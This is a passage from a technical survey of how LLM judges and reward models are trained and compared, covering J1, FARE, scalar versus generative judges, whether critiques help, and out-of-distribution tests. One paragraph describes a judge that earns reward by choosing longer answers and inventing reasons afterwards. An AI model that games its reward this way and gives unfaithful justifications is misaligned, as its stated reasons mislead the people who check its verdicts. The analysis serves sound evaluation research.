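$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(j_i\mid x)$$

Training makes judgments with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If six of eight judgments are correct, $A_i$ is 0.58 for each correct judgment and −1.73 for each incorrect one. If all eight are correct, every $A_i$ is 0 and the judge learns nothing from the item.

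J1 gives the best measure of what reinforcement learning adds, because Whitehouse and colleagues used the same 22,000 synthetic pairs that Meta had used for EvalPlanner. The table gives percentages of correct verdicts. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge notices when a response breaks instructions.

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | J1 70B |
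|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval, both orders | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

The 8B judge improved much more than the 70B one. At 70B, the JudgeBench difference is about 12 of 350 pairs, which could be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to report by its accuracy on RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores may be slightly too high.

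They also tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts and found that it slightly reduced performance. But GRPO's standard formula gives the same $A_i$ whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Unless their setup departs from that formula or treats unreadable verdicts differently, the two training runs should differ only by chance. The scores differed by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs, and by 2.6 on RM-Bench. Differences of this size between two training recipes are therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better, unless someone repeats the runs.

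#### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. In one version of J1, the judge received a reward only if it chose the right answer in both orders. They also trained a pointwise version, which can't have this bias because it scores each answer separately.

The pointwise judge is trained using only pairwise labels, which mark the better of two answers. The judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

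The table shows results for the 8B judges. A flip is a verdict that changes with the order, and a tie is a pair that the pointwise judge scores equally.

| Training | PPE Correctness, consistent accuracy | Flips or ties | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
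| Pairwise, reward for both correct | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE Correctness, the larger of the two tests, showing the judge both orders barely reduced flips, but making the reward depend on both verdicts did reduce them. Whitehouse and colleagues still left this reward out of the 8B model in their main results. Accuracy in a single order was slightly lower with it (58.4%, against 59.2% without it), so it's worth adding if consistency matters more than that small loss.

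The pointwise judge did best, partly because it scores answers separately. In this format, the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 42.9% on PPE Correctness and 46.3% on JudgeBench before it was trained as a judge. At 70B, the pointwise judge still led on PPE Correctness, 65.0% to 61.2%, but the two formats tied on JudgeBench.

The pointwise reward depends only on which score is higher. Scores of 9.1 and 9.0 get the same reward as 9 and 2, and adding two points to every score wouldn't change the reward. A judge trained this way can rank answers, but nothing in its training gives a score of 7 a fixed meaning. Anyone who wants to reject answers below a threshold has to choose it using human-labeled examples.

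#### Other judges trained with reinforcement learning

*J4R* also uses both orders of a pair, but it changes GRPO to treat them as equivalent starting points. RM-R1's developers applied GRPO to Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. JudgeLRM also learns from rewards based on its final judgment.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers used far more data, fine-tuning a 27B model on 1.27 million examples and then using reinforcement learning on 237,000, according to Whitehouse and colleagues. The resulting model scored 62.2% on the whole PPE benchmark, against 69.6% for J1 70B. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute J1's lead partly to its better synthetic data. But J1's base model is much larger than DeepSeek-GRM's and scored 65.8% before any judge training, so the comparison can't show which data or procedure is better.

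### FARE and large-scale rejection sampling

By late 2025, much of the research on judges had turned to reinforcement learning on fairly small data sets. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead trained FARE with rejection sampling on 2.5 million examples. These cover five tasks: comparing two answers, scoring one answer, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, and checking an answer without one.

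Training goes through the data in large batches:

1. The current judge writes four judgments for each input in the batch.
2. The software keeps one correct judgment at random, or drops the input if there is none.
3. The developers turn a fixed share of the examples into verdict-only examples by removing the critique.
4. They fine-tune the judge on the results, starting from its current weights, and the updated judge writes the judgments for the next batch.

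With $D_t$ for the judgments kept from batch $t$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(x,j)\in D_t} \log \pi_\theta(j\mid x)$$

This is the SFT objective with the judge's own correct judgments in place of a teacher's. The Self-Taught Evaluator works similarly, but it restarts from the original weights and reuses the same fairly small set of requests.

Within each batch, FARE trains first on the inputs that it judged correctly all four times and last on those it got right only once. This ordering raised the 8B model's score from 53.4 to 58.0 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the wrong step, but made little difference to pairwise comparison. As training went on, FARE also became more consistent when the two responses were swapped, without a special reward for this. The share of unchanged verdicts rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the 8B model and from 77.8%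 to 82.9% for the 20B model.

FARE-20B scored higher than J1 70B, but a large part of its lead comes from its base model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B:

| Model | JudgeBench, both orders | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 48.6% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| J1 70B | 60.0% | 72.9% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4% | 71.7% | 89.9% |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.5% |

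J1's training added 11.4 points on JudgeBench with 22,000 pairs, while FARE's added 4.9 with more than a hundred times as many examples. This doesn't prove that J1's procedure is better, because FARE started from a stronger model, which is harder to improve. A fair test would apply both procedures to the same base model and data.

FARE's training produced larger gains in finding wrong steps and judging tool use. FARE-20B's ProcessBench score rose from 73.9 to 84.4, and its accuracy on When2Call, a test of whether a model should use a software tool, rose from 61.3% to 76.7%. The When2Call gain is hard to interpret because the training data includes preference pairs from the same project. FARE's pointwise scores are less impressive. On FLASK, the 8B model's correlation with human ratings was 0.611, about the same as the 0.615 for GLIDER, an older and smaller model.

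### The recipes of 2026

Developers have not settled on one procedure since FARE. *FairJudge* uses DPO, and *Judging the Justification* uses SFT followed by DPO. *JURIST* (2026) tries DPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO to train judges of code. KTO can learn from correct and incorrect judgments without pairing them. ORPO combines the SFT and preference losses in one stage and needs no frozen copy of the model.

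*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that reasons and then gives the probability that one answer beats a fixed reference answer. Its developers trained it on preference pairs using reinforcement learning and a loss like the one used for scalar reward models. Such a loss penalizes a mistake more when the judge is more confident, unlike a reward of 0 or 1, which penalizes all mistakes equally.

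These projects use different base models, data and tests, so their results don't show which training recipe is strongest in 2026. FARE's recipe is a sensible baseline for a new judge because it scales to several tasks and takes less compute than full reinforcement learning. Developers should rerun it on a current base model, since a newer model may already grade as well as FARE without judge training.

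### What a correct verdict leaves untrained

Rejection sampling, DPO with label-sorted judgments, and reinforcement learning as in J1 all check only the verdict, not the critique. On the question about the Rosslyn Mountain Boys' albums, a judge might choose the answer "4" because "the band had already released four albums". All three procedures would treat this judgment as fully correct because the verdict is right, even though the band had released only two albums.

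Rejection sampling is especially likely to keep lucky guesses. If a judge picks between two answers at random, the chance that at least one of four judgments matches the label is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, and with the Self-Taught Evaluator's 15 judgments it is over 99.99%. The filter therefore keeps nearly all the pairs on which the judge is guessing, and adds a confident critique of each to the training data. If the label is wrong, that critique supports the wrong answer.

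Reinforcement learning is less affected by lucky guesses, because a judge that guesses earns the reward only half the time and the updates tend to cancel. But it still reinforces a bad reason that usually leads to the right verdict. If longer answers are better in most of the training pairs, for example, the judge can earn rewards by choosing the longer answer and inventing a reason afterwards.

This may be acceptable when only the verdict matters, but it's a serious problem if people read the critiques to check the judge or use them to revise an answer. Developers can make lucky guesses rarer by requiring the right verdict in both orders or by asking for the exact step that contains an error. Some also train on the quality of the reasoning. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) credits DeepSeekMath-V2 with adding meta-verification to judge training, which means checking the judge's assessment as well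 as its conclusion. *Judging the Justification* also supervises the justification. The model that checks the critiques can also be wrong, so people still need to read a sample of them.

### Choosing a procedure

SFT is the simplest choice for a developer who already has good critiques, for example from a company's own reviewers. It doesn't need much hardware. *Judging the Justification* used four GPUs with about 40 GB of memory each for both SFT and DPO, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Training the Prometheus 2 judges took about 800 GPU hours.

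If the data contains reliable verdicts but no critiques, one round of rejection sampling is a good first step. Adding DPO then takes little extra work because the sampling has already produced the incorrect judgments. DPO needs items that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so the model will learn little from a set of very easy or very hard pairs.

Reinforcement learning makes most sense when the judge is small, thousands of trustworthy labels are available, and the team can manage less stable training. J1's results suggest that a 70B judge gains less from it. If the labels record disputed matters of taste, more human labels are probably a better use of the money.

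Merging suits someone who has already trained a pointwise and a pairwise judge from the same base model. Averaging their weights takes almost no compute, and a test on held-out items will show whether it helped.

Developers with a narrow task can also start from an existing judge. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B on 15,000 more pairs about code, using one round of rejection sampling. Its consistent accuracy at judging the quality of software tests rose by 10.5 points, almost as much as the 11.7 points that the original 2.5 million examples had added.

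## Choosing the form of the output: critique, verdict or scalar score

The same labeled pairs can train a judge that writes a critique before its verdict, one that gives only a verdict, or one that returns only a numerical score. Writing a critique takes time on every item, so developers need evidence that critiques make verdicts more accurate or easier for people to understand.

### Scalar reward models

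Developers usually build a scalar reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's next-token prediction layer with a small layer that outputs one number. The model reads a request $x$ and one answer $y$, and the new layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a reward $r(x,y)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that older text classifiers such as BERT have the same structure.

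The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that the answer $y^+$ is preferable to $y^-$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)$$

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

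Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because both depend only on the gap between the scores. A reward of 1.2 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and the loss never compares answers to different requests. As with J1's pointwise scores, choosing a threshold for rejecting answers requires labeled examples.

Developers have tried many variants of this loss, but the gains have been small. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain version had the highest average, 93.8, and a temperature-adjusted version scored 93.7. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a scaled version, which gives a pair more weight if people expressed a stronger preference.

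If the labels mark individual answers as right or wrong, developers can train the same kind of model to output the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers call such a model a discriminative verifier.

### Generative judges and decision models

A generative judge keeps the original output layer, so its verdict is just another token. Most software takes the most probable token and discards the probabilities, but anyone who runs the weights can read them. Suppose that after writing a critique $c$, the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two gives the probability of a verdict for A:

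$$p(\text{A} \mid x, c) = \frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.18} = 0.80$$

The same method works for scores. Suppose a judge assigns the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the expected scores, which weight each score by its probability, are 4.3 and 3.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a proof that the expected score can separate answers that have the same most probable score.

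A decision model such as Jev doesn't write a critique. Given an answer and the yes/no question "Does this answer give the correct number of albums?", it reads both once and returns a probability for "yes", such as 0.93. For a choice between two answers, the user should still run the model with the answers in both orders and average the probabilities.

A decision model differs from a scalar reward model mainly in that it takes the question to be judged as part of its input each time. For a scalar reward model, the question is fixed implicitly by the training labels, and it is usually which answer people would prefer.

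### Hybrids that write a critique and then score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave one model both output layers. Their model, CLoud, writes a critique of a single answer, and then the reward layer scores the answer with the critique in view. They trained it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a Llama 3 model to imitate critiques written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.
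2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every training answer, and replace the teacher's critiques with these.
3. Add the reward layer and train the whole model on the new critiques, using the Bradley-Terry loss plus a multiple of the supervised fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

On RewardBench, CLoud beat a scalar model with the same base model and training pairs by 4.65 percentage points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. Training the reward layer on the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own lowered CLoud's score by 5.60 points at 8B, which would have left it about a point behind the scalar model, and by 3.03 points at 70B.

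The gain was smaller when the models picked the best of 16 answers. On Arena-Hard, CLoud's picks had a win rate 1.84 percentage points higher than the scalar model's at 8B and 0.89 points higher at 70B. Llama 3.1 405B labeled the training pairs, wrote the original critiques and judged the Arena-Hard comparison. CLoud was therefore trained on more of Llama's output than the scalar model was, which may explain some of CLoud's lead.

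Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a reward layer. They trained Gemma models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version answers immediately, much like a decision model. The other writes a step-by-step check first, and its score is the average over $K$ sampled checks, usually 32:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

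Three checks that gave 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 would average to a score of 0.65. For the grade-school math data, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training checks with access to a correct solution, and the researchers kept only checks whose verdict matched the label. They also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts.

In one test problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each before a 20% discount, and the solution gives 8 dollars as the total for both. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while a generative verifier calculated the correct total of 16 dollars and scored the solution 0.0015.

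The version that answers immediately did about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better. Written checks gave a larger gain. When choosing among 32 solutions to college mathematics questions, the verifier with written checks solved 56.1% and the discriminative verifier solved 53.0%. On elementary mathematics, they solved 91.1% and 90.6%. On abstract algebra, accuracy was 37.9% with no verifier, 50.0% with the discriminative verifier and 53.5% with written checks. The rise from 37.9% to 53.5% reported in the paper's abstract is therefore a comparison with using no verifier.

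Zhang and colleagues also report that on competition problems their verifier needed 6.4 times fewer solutions (5 instead of 32) to match the discriminative verifier's result. But at 32 checks per solution, their verifier has to write 160 checks, while the discriminative verifier only has to read each of its 32 solutions once.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes a hybrid that treats the critique as a hidden variable in the Bradley-Terry model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, taking into account the different critiques the judge could have written.

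### Does writing a critique improve the verdict?

Both of the 2024 hybrids were trained on text that the scalar baselines were not, so those experiments can't isolate the effect of writing a critique. A cleaner test is to run one trained model with and without the critique.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this with GPT-4o and three small open models, including Prometheus 2 7B. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the expected score, accuracy was higher without a critique in 30 of 40 comparisons. The results for Prometheus 2 depended heavily on the format:

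| Prometheus 2 7B | RewardBench, with critique | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with critique | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each answer separately | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Scores two answers together | 70.5% | 70.8% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Chooses the better answer | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

The first row is surprising because Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus 2 to write a critique before its score. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a critique commits the judge to one line of reasoning and hides its initial uncertainty. The scores do become more concentrated with a critique. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the score probabilities fell from 0.101 to 0.060, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the critique is wrong, the score is likely to be wrong too.

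When scoring each answer separately, Prometheus 2 was less accurate with a critique (61.3%) than without one (77.6%) on RewardBench's reasoning items. Critiques might be expected to help most on these items, where one answer may be working code and the other may contain a bug. But the critiques were short, and a small model from 2024 may have misread the code.

Longer reasoning by a newer model gave the opposite result. In a 2026 study of 14 decision models, Subramanian ran Qwen3.5-4B as a control, with and without thinking (reasoning written out before the answer). Thinking raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench, where the judge must work out which answer is correct, and from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar. Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, scored 66.6% on JudgeBench. The thinking runs used only one order of the answers, and many hit a length limit that forced a verdict,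 but an 18-point gain is too large for these details to explain.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1, a generative judge, from ordinary Llama models that did not already reason before answering. Some researchers have concluded that a generative judge needs a base model that does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training one from Llama 3.3 70B failed and that a reasoning model worked. Given J1's success, that failure may have had more to do with the training recipe.

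Whether reasoning helps also depends on how much the judge has to work out. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small prompted models mark answers as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Thirteen models did this both in 10 tokens and with up to 8,192. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the short output on mathematics, where the judge often only had to compare two final answers, and eight were more accurate with the long output on general reasoning. Qwen3-4B gained the most from reasoning on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. However, eight out of 13 is a narrow majority, and the short-output prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer.

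In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison of trained judges. They trained discriminative and generative verifiers from the same base models and tested them on questions from 14 fields. A generative verifier that gave one verdict on the whole solution improved results in every field and was the most reliable overall. One that gave a verdict on each step did badly. It stopped at the first mistake, so it could reject a long solution that went wrong and then recovered.

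This is good evidence for using a generative verifier on such questions, but it doesn't prove that writing a critique helps, because the generative verifiers also learned from critiques by a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and averaged ten samples per solution.

The case for critiques is weaker on preference items. On MT-Bench's human votes, all three small models tested by Wang, Zhang and Choi scored single answers more accurately without a critique, and GPT-4o was about equally accurate either way (83.2% without, 83.6% with). However, CLoud beat its scalar baseline on RewardBench's chat items after training on critiques written by a 405B-parameter model. A developer grading tone or helpfulness should therefore test the judge without critiques before adding them.

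The quality of the critique also matters. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes scalar models that read critiques written by other models. With LLaMA-7B as the base, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques by Llama 2 7B Chat. These results should be read with some caution, because several of the models in the same table scored only about 20% on the chat items, far below chance.

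### Scalar models that match generative judges

Scalar models can still compete with much larger generative ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight scalar models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their comparison includes these results, in percentages:

| Model | Form | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | Scalar | 85.2 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
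| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 |
| J1 8B | Generative | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| J1 70B | Generative | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek-distilled) | Generative | 90.9 | – | – | 83.9 |

The 0.6B scalar model beat J1 8B on three of the four tests, and the 8B scalar model beat J1 70B or came within a tenth of a point of it on all four. The lead includes PPE Correctness, where written reasoning should be most useful. FARE-20B, a later generative judge, scores 74.4% on PPE Correctness, about level with the 8B scalar model, and 90.5% on RM-Bench, well ahead of it.

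Skywork's results are most likely due to its data. Its models learned from 26 million pairs, while J1 used 22,000. People checked a small part of the data with search engines and other tools, and a group of strong language models labeled more of it by majority vote, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The scalar models therefore learned partly from the verdicts of generative judges. With this approach, the compute-heavy judging happens once, during labeling, instead of every time someone uses the model.

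The plateau that *Think Twice* (2025) claims for scalar models probably reflects older training data. The paper, which presents a competing generative design, uses the example of INF-ORM, a 70B model that averages 78.8 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The 8B Skywork model averages 85.8 on the same three benchmarks, by its developers' figures. The two papers also report different RM-Bench scores for INF-ORM (70.9 and 75.4), so gaps of a few points between papers mean little.

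*Think Twice* also reports that JudgeLRM-7B, which reasons before its verdict, averages only 64.3 and scores below even the weaker scalar models. A small classifier has also matched some early generative judges. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, nevertheless repeats the common claim that generative models handle unfamiliar data better. Lee and colleagues' experiments support this claim for checking solutions, but nobody has shown it for judges in general.

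### Do critiques explain verdicts?

A critique explains a verdict only if it influenced the verdict. A language model generates each token using only the tokens before it, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. JudgeLM writes its scores first, so its explanations can't have affected them. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a narrower spread of score probabilities when the critique comes first, which suggests that it does affect the score.

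Even an influential critique can be wrong. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on pairs from HelpSteer3. Critiques were flawed for 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7B version of RM-R1, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper summarizes its findings as 20–30%, which leaves out the two higher figures. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

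One of their examples concerns the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both answers were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Someone who read only the judge's critique would think the second answer was accurate.

These percentages depend on the definition of a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main points in each critique with those in the human reviewer's, so a valid reason that the reviewer didn't mention could count as a flaw. Gemini also assessed its own critiques. Its comparison of main points was right on 45 of the 49 critiques that the researchers labeled by hand.

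The study doesn't count direct contradictions, where the critique favors one answer but the verdict is for the other. A developer can measure these by hiding the verdicts and asking people which answer each critique supports. Giving the critiques to another model is riskier if it has no human feedback to compare them with. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether the 49 critiques were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73%, GPT-5 mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%.

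Training can reduce the problem if human critiques are available. The same researchers gave a judge extra reward when its verdict was correct and its main points overlapped with the human reviewer's. For both models they tried, this worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. They trained a separate model to predict the extra reward for items without human critiques.

*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a more detailed measure of critique quality. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and matches each claim in the judge's critique to at most one item on it. With $a$ claims, $h$ checklist items and a total match of $M$, the score is

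$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

A critique with six claims that fully matches three of four items scores 0.6. Adding four irrelevant claims would lower the score to 0.43, so the judge can't raise the score by padding the critique.

### Speed, ties, calibration and new rubrics

**Speed.** A scalar reward model or decision model processes the input once, while a generative judge runs again for every token it writes. On a laptop graphics card, Subramanian measured a median of 0.70 seconds per judgment for Kev-4B and 117 seconds for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking. Sampling several critiques multiplies the work and may help only a little. Averaging up to 16 critiques improved CLoud's accuracy by at most 0.70 points, and only on reasoning items.

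A judge can also save its reasoning for difficult items. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a model that makes five parallel attempts at a verdict and reasons at length only if the results differ too much.

Coarse scores often produce ties between two answers, which scalar rewards rarely do. When Wang, Zhang and Choi took the most probable score on a 9-point scale, GPT-4o tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 35%. Ties remained common on a 99-point scale, at 20% and 24%. On the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale, the expected score (the average weighted by the judge's probabilities) picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Users of an open judge can use the expected score without retraining the model.

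**Calibration.** A judge is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration matters when software accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a person. Decision models return a probability by design, but some are far better calibrated than others. In Subramanian's tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.9 percentage points for Jev and 13.2 for Clef.

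The probability that a generative judge gives after a single critique may be too extreme, because it is conditioned on that critique. Averaging over several critiques accounts for disagreement between them. The Bradley-Terry formula also converts scalar scores into a probability, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for requests unlike those in training.

**New rubrics.** A generative judge or decision model can read a new rubric in its input, although it may not follow the rubric well. A scalar reward model learns one standard from its training labels, and changing that standard usually means collecting new preference pairs and retraining the model. CLoud has much the same limitation, because its reward layer is also trained on preference pairs. Ankner and colleagues leave custom rubrics to future work.

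### Which form suits which use

| Use | Form to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking many answers to ordinary requests | Scalar reward model | One pass per answer, few ties and no position bias |
| Checking mathematics, code or reasoning without a reference answer | Generative judge that reasons at length | The judge has to work out what is correct |
| Comparing a final answer with a known correct one | Decision model or short verdict | Long reasoning often adds little |
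| Sending uncertain items to a person | Decision model | It returns a probability quickly; check calibration on labeled items |
| Grading with rubrics that change often | Generative judge or decision model | Both can read the rubric with each item |
| Scoring single answers on a fixed scale | Generative judge, using the expected score | It separates answers that whole-number scores would tie; test it with and without critiques |
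| Giving feedback to writers or developers | Generative judge that writes the critique first | People need the text, but should check a sample for errors |
| Ranking difficult solutions when time matters less | Hybrid or generative verifier | It combines written reasoning with a fine-grained score |

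## Testing a judge outside its training distribution

Developers usually report a judge's accuracy on held-out items built the same way as its training data. In use, the grading format, the prompt, the criterion, the model that writes the answers and the kind of request may all differ from training. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested all of these changes except answers from newer models. They ran each of the public JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus models on the others' test sets. All four judges date from 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the same tests are worth running on a new judge.

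### Changing the grading format

JudgeLM and PandaLM learned only to compare pairs, Prometheus learned only to score single answers, and Auto-J learned both. The first three test columns below show the percentage of pairs on which each judge agrees with the labels. Ties are allowed, so a random guess is right about a third of the time. The last column shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the target scores on Prometheus's synthetic test.

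| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing pairs | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

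Prometheus did worse than random guessing when it had to choose between two answers, probably in large part because of unusable output. Tan and colleagues found that several fine-tuned judges scored below 50% on JudgeBench, and they saw many ties, invalid verdicts and contradictions in the outputs.

Prometheus could still tell better answers from worse ones. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the two scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. On Auto-J's test it reached 47.8%, higher than JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. For someone with a pointwise judge and a pairwise task, this workaround is therefore worth trying before looking for another judge.

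Moving to a new test set in a familiar format did much less damage. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat it. Huang and colleagues write that all four judges did best in their own training format, which is true, but Auto-J's results suggest that the problem is training on one format only. Auto-J saw just 960 single answers in training, and its correlation on the Prometheus test was close to GPT-3.5's. (It also had a larger base model than JudgeLM or PandaLM, which may account for part of this.)

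The same failure appears in a recent image judge. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30B Qwen3 model to answer yes/no questions about single images, such as whether an image is safe. It then changed only the format, asking the model to choose between two images on the same task. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the possible verdicts.

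| Training | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Image matches text, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The supervised judge had the best score in the format it was trained on and the worst in the new one, where it scored far below the model it started from. On safety, the judge trained with reinforcement learning kept about three quarters of its lead over the prompted model (9.1 points on pairs, against 12.4 on single images). Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the smaller loss, but it could also be because that judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, while the supervised judge learned to produce the label. On matching images to text, reinforcement learning added only about a point over prompting.

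### Changing the prompt

Huang and colleagues tried two standard ways of improving a prompt: asking the judge to explain itself before giving a verdict, and including two to four worked examples.

When prompted for an explanation, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format, so their accuracy barely changed. Worked examples did not help PandaLM and reduced JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's test.

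The paper says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by contrast, improved by a large margin with both methods, but its figures don't support that for worked examples. Worked examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, and they helped GPT-3.5 on one test and hurt it on the other. Asking for an explanation first did help, by 1.3 points for GPT-4 and by 2.7 and 5.6 points for GPT-3.5. These results suggest that the general models followed the instruction to explain first and the fine-tuned judges didn't, and that worked examples could lower the accuracy of both kinds of model.

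A newer model can depend just as heavily on its training prompt. *Augur* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B that chooses among five actions in response to a product or policy change. It was right on 73% of 11 cases with the exact prompt used in the finished application, but on none with a generic instruction, because it named actions that weren't on the list. The sample is small and the model doesn't grade other models' answers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a formatting failure can look like a complete failure of judgment.

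Evaluators should run a fine-tuned judge with its developers' exact prompt before comparing it with anything else. A second run with a reworded prompt measures how much the prompt can be adapted. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports similar tests, including small variations in the output format.

### Changing the criterion

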